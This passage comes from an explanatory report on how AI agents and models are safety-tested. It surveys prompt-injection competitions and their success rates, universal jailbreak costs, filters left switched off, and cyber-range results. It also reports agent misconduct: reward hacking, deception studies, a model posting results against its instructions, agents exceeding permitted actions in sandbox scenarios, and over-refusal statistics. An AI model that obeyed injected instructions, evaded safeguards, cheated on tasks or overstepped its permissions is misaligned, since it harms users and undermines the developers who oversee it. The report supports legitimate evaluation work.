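The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that also build frontier models. That count may be too high, because elsewhere in the paper Staufer and colleagues say that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have their own cards.

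Nine agents had results on capability benchmarks for coding or computer use, but only five of the 30 agents had published internal safety results, so at least four of the nine reported capability alone. Stanford HAI's tables show a similar gap, but for these agents very little information of either kind is available.

Disclosure varied by product type. Staufer and colleagues found no information in 66% of the safety fields for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one. Developers did not disclose more about more autonomous agents. Comet, which carries out tasks without pausing for approval, had no published safety evaluation of its own, although security researchers had found several ways to hijack it with text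 on web pages.

### What missing information proves

Staufer and colleagues write "none found" where they found no public information and "none" where they confirmed that something did not exist. Developers may have tested some of the 25 agents privately, so "none found", like an empty cell in Stanford HAI's tables, does not mean that no testing took place. HubSpot, for example, hired an outside firm to try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the methods nor the results. The researchers read only English and Mandarin sources, so they may have missed documents in other languages.

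Without the missing information, a customer or regulator can't check whether the agent is safe. That matters more for agents than for chatbots because several companies often share responsibility for one product. For example, HubSpot builds Breeze on OpenAI's models. HubSpot's customers decide what their agents may do but can't inspect the model, and OpenAI can't foresee every use. If each company assumes that another has tested the finished agent, it may go untested.

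The Index is also a year old, and it leaves out specialised agents and those that companies use only internally. Some developers now report more. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 has a section on agent safety that reports tests of malicious coding and computer use, influence operations and prompt injection.

### Compliance with harmful requests

Benchmarks for agents measure three main kinds of failure: carrying out a harmful request, obeying instructions hidden in content the agent reads, and causing harm that nobody asked for.

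AgentHarm is the best-known test of how agents respond to harmful requests. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), it has 110 basic tasks, expanded to 440 with variations, in 11 categories that include fraud and cybercrime. An agent must use two to eight simulated tools to complete a task, so the benchmark measures competence as well as willingness. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed about half of the harmful tasks without a jailbreak and complied with 73% when jailbroken.

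Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Newer benchmarks use requests that are harder to recognise as harmful. In *AgentHazard* (2026), each step looks plausible, but together the steps expose private data or destroy files. SafePro has 275 tasks from 51 occupations, and most models behaved unsafely on about half of them or more.

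### Resistance to hidden instructions

AgentDojo, from 2024, tests whether an agent obeys instructions planted in the material it reads. *SecOPD* (2026) gives its make-up: 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, set in an office workspace, a bank, a travel agency and the messaging service Slack. AgentDojo has three scores:

- how often the agent completes the user's task with no attack
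- how often it completes the user's task during an attack
- how often it carries out the attacker's goal

Developers need all three, because an agent that does nothing would get a perfect security score. An agent can also complete the user's task and the attacker's in the same run, so success at the user's task doesn't mean the attack failed.

An agent could also do well on AgentDojo by ignoring every instruction it finds in a document, but real work often requires following some of them. AgentDyn, a successor, therefore includes helpful instructions from third parties, as well as longer tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, according to *StepGuard* (2026). AgentDyn has 560 attack cases. *AutoDojo* (2026), which describes another successor, reports AgentDyn results for only two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, because of the cost. Both models were well behind the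 frontier by then, a common problem with academic tests of agents.

### The 2025 public competition

Competitions can test agents against far more attackers than a research team could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest such competition up to that time, which Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute and several leading developers sponsored it, and the organisers offered $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents based on 22 models, whose names the organisers concealed.

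The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, a medical assistant had access to patients' records, and the attacker's goal was to make it disclose another patient's records. The attackers' goals fell into four groups: leaking confidential information, adopting a harmful objective, producing prohibited content and taking prohibited actions. AI judges scored each attempt, and human experts heard appeals.

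Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, or roughly 3.4%. Every model failed repeatedly, and attackers achieved every type of violation they attempted. The success rate per user session was higher, at 12.7%, and varied with the route of attack. Attackers who addressed the agent directly succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for those who hid instructions in outside material. For prohibited actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8% respectively. The organisers did not assign attackers to the two routes at random, so differences in scenarios or effort may explain some of the gap, but a test of direct requests alone would still have missed most of the danger.

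Gray Swan's researchers then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. Most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. More capable models were not reliably more resistant.

### Current results on hidden instructions

Dziemian and colleagues later ran a second competition that tested only hidden instructions. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also concealed it from the user, as in the email example. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates probably overstate the risk from a single real attempt, because participants could read the whole conversation before writing their instructions, which real attackers can rarely do.

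Attackers can try more than once, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a different Gray Swan benchmark with very strong attacks. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the figure for a hundred would have been above 99%. The lower figure suggests the model consistently resisted some attacks and was much weaker against others.

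*AutoPI* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now use the benchmark from the second competition in their reports. Scores have improved quickly. On a general Gray Swan test, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In 129 scenarios, no attack on browser agents running Opus 5 succeeded.

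This is progress, but the true failure rate could still be about 2% even with a perfect score in 129 scenarios. A stronger attacker might also do better, as Gray Swan's did against Fable 5.1.

### Harm that nobody asked for

WorkBench measures accidents by giving an agent 690 office tasks, 26 tools and a simulated inbox, calendar, customer database, project board and set of website statistics. A program then compares the final records with the correct ones, so it detects a message sent to the wrong person even if the agent reports success. Styles and Miller found that harmful side effects fell from 26% of tasks for GPT-4 in 2024 to 1.9% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, while the completion rate rose from 43% to 98%.

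Part of that improvement came from corrections to the benchmark, which raised GPT-4's completion rate by eight percentage points. Models may also have seen the tasks in training, because the full set has been public since 2024. But the trend is clear among the 24 models that Styles and Miller tested on the corrected version, and the models that completed the most tasks generally did the least damage.

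The accidents in WorkBench are mostly failures of competence, so it makes sense that better models have fewer of them. Results are much worse on benchmarks that test whether an agent notices that an ordinary task would cause harm. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), frontier coding agents completed more than 95% of harmless-looking tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing the harm that the benchmark checks for. Weaker models helped to build the benchmark, some as targets, so it probably concentrates on situations where agents go wrong. The 37.0% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents complete everyday work without causing harm.

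Agents act unsafely much more often when a task has no safe way to finish it. *AURA-Eval* (2026) compared 20 models on tasks with and without a safe solution. Frontier models acted unsafely in 5.4–7.4% of cases when a safe solution existed and in 26.8–40.0% when the only safe choice was to stop or intervene. A benchmark in which every task has a safe solution would therefore make agents look much safer than they are. Anthropic's sandbox test avoids this problem because most of its scenarios have no permitted solution. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 went beyond what was permitted in 39% of the scenarios, far more often than Mythos 5.2.

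A low rate of harm can also mean that an agent did very little. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, and pairs each hazardous task with a harmless twin. Three of the five proprietary models in one comparison completed only 24.2–65.5% of the harmless twins. Without these twins, GPT-6.1 Sol at a high effort setting would have looked like one of the safest agents available, because it caused harm in 0.2% of hazardous runs. It ran out of steps in 93% of those runs.

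### Long tasks and groups of agents

These benchmarks mostly use short tasks. WorkBench allows an agent 20 steps, and Dziemian and colleagues gave each agent a single turn, in which it could use several tools. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Agents can now work for hours or days, which gives errors more time to build up.

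OpenAI found one such problem in its long-running model, which remembered its instructions less well as a session went on. After further training, the model remembered and followed them for longer. A 20-step test would probably have missed the problem. The company concluded that tests need to match the length of real tasks, but that makes them slow and expensive to repeat.

Groups of agents have even less coverage. AgentHarm, AgentDojo and WorkBench all score one agent at a time. Yet six products in the AI Agent Index, all business platforms, already support a protocol that lets agents communicate with one another.

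Agents can also influence each other without a direct connection. An OpenAI model posted a coding result on a public website against its instructions. When another company later evaluated Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on the same problem, Opus found the post and built on the idea. The effect was harmless, but an error or a hidden instruction could spread the same way. Using a second agent to check the first may not help much if both run on the same model, and almost all agents in the Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Participants in both competitions also found attacks that worked on many models.

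### Evidence on loss of control

The most serious concern about agents is loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. For their review of 19 studies, Uuk and colleagues chose eight properties that could contribute to it. Three reviewers scored each study independently and settled disagreements by majority vote.

Strategic deception had the most evidence, with seven assessments. Four gave weak support for it, one gave weak evidence against it, and two were too flawed to support a judgement. The only two studies of autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps the copies running, reached opposite conclusions. Both studies of self-preservation used artificial crises. In one, a harmful action was the only way for the model to keep pursuing its goal, so the study may have measured problem-solving more than any tendency to resist shutdown.

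The reviewers judged situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell a test from real use, to be "weakly implausible", but acknowledged that more generous scoring would reverse that judgment. Bengio and colleagues later provided evidence against it, reporting that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

Uuk and colleagues favoured influential studies, which probably gave extra weight to striking positive results. They also warn that realistic evidence on the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to gather responsibly. A fully realistic test of self-replication, for example, would require researchers to let a model try to spread beyond their control. The reviewers recommend more monitoring and incident reporting after release, but caution that the worst incidents might go undetected or be irreversible.

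## Safeguards against misuse: public red-teaming results

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of safety tests on current models, including red teaming of their safeguards against misuse. Gray Swan is the security firm that ran the 2025 competition in attacking AI agents.

### How the tracker works

Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks, run new models on them and publish a report on each model. By early December 2026 the tracker had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. The firm keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but outsiders therefore can't examine them or repeat the tests.

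Two of the benchmarks measure safeguards against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. They use single-turn attempts of one message and multi-turn attempts, in which the attacker continues the conversation. The score is the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards, so lower is better. Both have results for 54 models.

A third benchmark measures a propensity. It gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat to complete them, which researchers call reward hacking. Only 20 models have a score. These are the newest models with results on all three:

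| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Attacks on Gemini 4 Neon's chemical safeguards succeeded about four times as often as attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra's, although the reports on the two models are a day apart. Another new Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6% of runs. The amount of testing also varies, with 16 results in Astra's report and 8 in Neon's.

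Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public competitions, which have paid more than $1 million in prizes since September 2024. In the latest competition, from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and got past the safeguards 157,308 times (2.8%). The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates are not comparable with the benchmark scores, because the competition counts every message as an attempt.

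Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the results. It sells testing and protection for AI systems, so alarming results advertise its services but could also offend the developers that use them. Anthropic, for example, relied on Gray Swan's attackers to test Fable 5.1. The tracker also includes a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the company appears to be grading its own product. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that such conflicts are common among outside evaluators. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy and the data behind its charts, but it keeps test items private, so readers still have to trust its grading.

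### What a low success rate means over many attempts

A success rate of 1.4% sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards and 50 attempts, this is 1 − 0.986^50, or about 51%.

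| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 13% | 51% | 76% |
| 5.7% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 44% | 95% | 99.7% |

On these assumptions, an attacker needs about 50 attempts to have an even chance of success against Astra's stronger safeguards, compared with about 12 against Neon's.

Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. The 1.4% is an average over many attacks and requests. If 1.4% of the attacks always worked and the rest never did, someone who repeated one attack 50 times would still have only a 1.4% chance of success. But a skilled attacker learns from each failure, so later attempts may have a better chance than the first.

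Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants in the November competition, about a quarter, ever got past a safeguard, although participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average. If every message had had the same independent 2.8% chance of success, a person who sent just 50 would have had a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. Some participants probably gave up after a few messages, but skill and persistence must also have varied widely.

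The formula also assumes that nobody stops the attacker. Suppose a developer notices one failed attempt in ten and closes the account. At 1.4% per attempt, the attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account is

0.014 / (0.014 + 0.986 × 0.1) ≈ 12%

Without bans, an attacker with unlimited time would almost certainly succeed. Even with bans, someone who could open five accounts would raise the 12% chance of success to almost half, so bans work best when a developer can also recognise a returning user. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that a monitoring method Anthropic has used since June can find misuse that other defences miss.

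These defences work only where the developer has turned them on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled logging, which would have made any misuse much harder to detect. A red team that attacked the public product would not have found the gap.

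### Universal jailbreaks

With a universal jailbreak, an attacker doesn't need to find a new way past a model's safeguards for each request. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of government testing of more than 30 systems. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested. The forbidden information they could extract with these jailbreaks was about as accurate as answers from a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

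The best safeguards had nevertheless become much harder to break. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

The fortyfold rise compares only two systems, so it doesn't establish a general rate of progress. It also concerns biological misuse, which is one of the most heavily defended subjects. On other subjects the institute often found jailbreaks much more easily, and some models answered certain malicious requests without one. The measure also doesn't show whether the answers were dangerous, because it doesn't capture whether they were correct or whether a novice could have used them.

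FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. In July 2026 the nonprofit ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four leading models. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find a universal jailbreak that worked in every subject tested, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

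This is consistent with the institute's finding that every system could be broken, because FAR.AI's main figures apply to attackers who put in little effort. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The strongest safeguards may stop casual attackers but still fail against specialists who have plenty of time.

Both organisations attribute the differences mainly to investment. In the institute's analysis of attacks from the 2025 agent competition, models' scores on the GPQA science test accounted for less than 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found already has a known defence, and its published minimum standard consists entirely of measures that some developers already use. A company can therefore release a highly capable model with poor safeguards. One company's good safeguards protect the public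 less if attackers can switch to an equally capable model that is easy to break.

### Single prompts and whole conversations

Many older safety tests send a model one message and judge one reply. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots on a scale from Poor to Excellent. Several leading models have earned Good or Very Good for their handling of ordinary prompts, but most models have scored lower when the prompts included a jailbreak. Even the jailbreak version doesn't test repeated attempts. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compares 15 models under single-turn and multi-turn attack. It notes that AILuminate and HarmBench are single-turn by design, and concludes that such benchmarks understate the risk from repeated attempts. Like Gray Swan, Cisco sells AI security, so it has a similar interest in the results.

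Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) makes a similar criticism from a developer's side. The paper points out that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests somebody built. Those tests can mislead even when nobody intends them to. Ryan notes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that results can change when the answer options are reordered or when multiple-choice questions are replaced with open ones.

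The paper's main objection to testing with single prompts is that people usually extract harmful help gradually. A model may handle the first message well and fail by the fifth. In one of Anthropic's examples, described by Business Standard, a user prepares a romance scam by asking a series of questions that may each look harmless. Only the whole conversation shows that the user intends to target vulnerable people.

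Anthropic recommends using a second AI model to play the user. Unlike a fixed script, the simulated user can respond to what the tested model says. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point in the conversation.

That rule is strict, and it makes scores depend on conversation length. A model with an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake in each reply will fail about 5% of five-reply conversations and 18% of twenty-reply ones. Two developers could follow Anthropic's advice and still publish figures that can't be compared, unless they also report how long the conversations were.

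Developers often use a model to grade the replies because people can't read them all, but this adds another source of error. According to Business Standard, Anthropic cautions that such graders may favour long answers or models from their own company, or may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. Anthropic recommends checking the model's grades against those of human experts.

### Refusing legitimate requests

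A refusal rate is easy to measure, but a model can get a perfect one by refusing everything. In Anthropic's clearest example, a person expresses suicidal thoughts. A model that declines to discuss suicide would do well on a refusal test but fail to offer support or point the person towards human help. Many questions in biology and cybersecurity have both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic argues that "an appropriate response is rarely a flat refusal" in these areas, and that a model should help with the legitimate part and withhold the details an attacker would need.

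This standard is hard to apply because someone has to decide what counts as appropriate. A program can count refusals, but judging how much detail to give a biologist takes expertise and leaves more room for leniency, which matters when a company grades its own model. Outsiders can more easily check the results if the company follows Anthropic's advice to measure both harmful compliance and unnecessary refusal, provided it publishes both numbers.

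Results for Claude Opus 4.5 show why it is useful to measure refusals of harmless requests as well. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that the model responded appropriately to 99.78% of harmful requests, which left almost no room for a later model to improve. Its refusals of harmless requests rose to 0.23%, from 0.05% for an earlier model. That rate is still low, but over a million harmless requests it would mean 2,300 wrong refusals instead of 500.

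Misuse filters can also make it harder for outsiders to measure a model's capability, by intercepting prompts that the model itself would have answered. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how this happened to independent testers of Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, an older model answered any prompt that the filters flagged, and testers had to search separate logs to learn which model had produced each answer. Most testers used the API, which returned a refusal for flagged prompts.

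Newer benchmarks test whether safeguards block harmful answers and still allow useful ones. One is Scale AI's FORTRESS, which has more than 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts. FORTRESS is one of five evaluations in an index described in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index, launched on 1 December, begins to fill the gap in safety testing by comparison sites.

For each type of harm, the index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to refusals. The extra weight is reasonable for the harms it covers, because helping to make a chemical weapon is far worse than refusing a chemistry student's harmless question. It would be harder to justify for hacking questions, where security staff and criminals often need the same information.

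### Which kinds of misuse get tested

Public red-teaming covers chemical and biological weapons best. Gray Swan has a separate benchmark for each, the UK institute has studied biological safeguards closely, and FAR.AI and Artificial Analysis both include chemical and biological requests. They get this attention because they could kill many people. They also suit red-teaming, because few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent. The UK institute points out that safeguards are easier to build where blocking requests prevents little useful work.

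Cyberattacks have less coverage, although they are already happening. Zhang and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations. They also cite later campaigns by criminals and hacktivists. FAR.AI and Artificial Analysis test cyber requests. Gray Swan has a general category for security, but its four categories of catastrophic risk are chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Grok 4.5's result suggests that a good score on weapons can't replace a cyber test, because the cheapest way to break that model was through cyber requests.

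Most testing for fraud comes from separate research projects. Mai, Gausen and colleagues, in *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, worked with law enforcement and policy experts to build tests of romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. They tested only text, not cloned voices or faked video. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, used eight AI models to play both scammers and targets in English and Chinese. A simulated target lets researchers study a scam without harming anyone, though it may be more or less gullible than a real person. Both projects used conversations of several turns because scammers have to build trust over time. A test that sends one prompt and counts refusals is therefore especially poorly suited to fraud.

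Testing on other subjects is further behind. Artificial Analysis includes self-harm and child safety but has postponed non-consensual sexual imagery, malicious use of tools and the disclosure of personal data to later versions, along with bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right response. The harms that are easiest to agree on are therefore scored first, whether or not they are the most common.

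### Open-weight models

Safeguards are weakest on models whose weights anyone can download, because users can easily remove refusals and filters, and the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded or close a user's account. The UK institute's experts broke the safeguards on these models much faster than those on well-defended proprietary models.

Artificial Analysis takes this into account by testing open-weight models without safety classifiers, while it tests proprietary models through their developers' own services. The comparison gives a developer no credit for supplying a good filter with its weights, because a malicious user would not install it. A jailbreak rate can also make an open-weight model look safer than it is, because an attacker can retrain the model instead of jailbreaking it.

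Training choices still affect how such models behave for people who leave the safeguards in place. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) found that Llama models had the largest gap between single-turn and multi-turn attacks, while results for Google's small Gemma model were more balanced between the two. The paper suggests that this reflects the companies' priorities, since Meta leaves more of the safety work to developers who build on its models.

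A more lasting defence may be to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The UK institute reports early evidence that this can work without damaging useful abilities, but it is not yet clear how precise or effective the method is.

Strong safeguards on the leading proprietary models mainly delay misuse. The institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers getting easy access to it. Governments and companies can use this time to strengthen their defences. In December 2025 the institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind proprietary ones.

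## Testing fast-growing capability: the UK institute's cyber evaluations

The faster dangerous capabilities grow, the less time defenders have to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured that growth most closely in hacking. It has tested models' hacking skills since 2023 and has had to keep building harder tests because the old ones became too easy.

### From short exercises to whole networks

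AISI began by questioning chatbots about hacking, then moved to capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a small target system and find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers. The model may have to work out what a compiled program does or exploit a flaw in a website. The exercises have four levels of difficulty. In early 2024 models completed just over 10% of tasks at the apprentice level, which suits a person with less than a year's experience. By December 2025 they completed about half. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded at that level 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

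Each of these exercises tests one skill, whereas a real intruder has to chain dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes "Cooling Tower" as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The third range in the table, "Zero Energy", is AISI's hardest so far.

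| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

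Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could both finish the attack, but their ranking is less certain because ten attempts are too few to distinguish a success rate of 30% from one of 60% with any confidence. The average number of steps completed gives a fuller picture because it counts partial progress. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

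A failure on a range can also be hard to interpret. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so the result showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

The two earlier ranges were also easier than many real targets. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks.

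### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. AISI's designers had planted weaknesses for the model to find in the earlier ranges, but they planted none in this one. The model had no login details and had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research section's main administrator account.

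AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest cyber range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours at a cost of $429. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

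These results are much more consistent than those on The Last Ones. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this network is probably higher.

It is less clear how well the result carries over to real companies. A mistake in the network's router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they started in a better position than AISI intended, though still without a login. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several other differences from a real company. The range had no security team, AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the network used no cloud services, which is unusual today.

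AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software around the model, a larger budget or a human helper might improve it. That is a fair description of the models' ability on this network, but not of their chances against a defended company, where a security team might stop them. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises British organisations on security, makes the same distinction in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

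### Measuring capability in human time

AISI has too few ranges to calculate a trend, so it uses the short exercises instead. It assigns each exercise the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts doing the work for more than a third of the exercises and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on every exercise and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the time a human would need increases.

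The method comes from METR. In its usual form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log₂ *t*))

where *a* reflects the model's overall skill and *b* how quickly it gets worse as tasks get longer. Setting *P* to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times in five:

log₂ *t*₈₀ = (*a* − 1.39) / *b*

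If *a* is 4.16 and *b* is 0.69, the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes, while the 50% horizon, where the model succeeds half the time, is a little over an hour. The headline number therefore depends heavily on the success rate chosen. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is how long a person would take, and the model may be faster or slower.

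The time a person needs for a task is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for a model, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard. But it lets evaluators put models from different years on one scale.

AISI estimates the doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. METR's separate tests of software engineering imply 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either of AISI's trends predicted, and in May 2026 AISI could not tell whether they marked a one-off jump or a new, faster trend.

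One reason for this uncertainty is saturation, which happens when a test becomes too easy to distinguish the best models. AISI's longest exercise takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth when AISI removed its limit on computing. If a model's success rate never drops within the range of the test, evaluators can't tell where it would drop, so they can't locate the horizon.

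Building harder tests takes time too. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, and at a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon slightly more than doubles in that period. Designers therefore have to plan for models much more capable than those they can test when they start.

### How quickly a result goes out of date

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. With a doubling time of four months, a three-month-old result understates the current frontier by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7. The table compares this illustration with AISI's own estimates.

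| Doubling time | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 4 months (illustration) | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8.0 |

The older a result is, the more an error in the doubling time distorts an estimate updated from it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covered models released up to October 2025 and gave a doubling time of roughly eight months. A reader who used that rate to correct for the 14 months to December 2026 would multiply the horizon by 3.4. If the doubling time were actually 4.7 months, the correct factor would be 7.9.

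The formula describes the best models available at a given time, not how a particular model changes, although a developer may update a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview between AISI's two tests. AISI also warns that its curve is neither a forecast nor a fixed law. A horizon twice as long does not mean twice the danger. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, a jump that a smooth curve would not have predicted.

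Results on open-weight models go out of date in a similar way. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Defenders therefore have less time to adapt before open-weight models match the frontier's hacking capabilities.

### Caps on computing budget

All of the horizons above come from tests in which AISI capped each model at 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and evaluators count them to measure how much computing a model uses. Caps keep tests affordable and comparable. AISI explained in March 2026 that they used to make little difference, because older models soon got stuck and wasted any extra tokens.

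Newer models keep making progress. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measured how models' success rates changed across a range of token budgets. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the frontier's 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. About 8% of the hacking exercises required at least 10 million tokens to solve. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

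A token cap distorts results most on long tasks. The researchers compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run of each task with the time a person would need, and the two rose together. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. A model with a small budget therefore runs out of tokens on the longest tasks first, and the evaluators may mistake this for a lack of ability.

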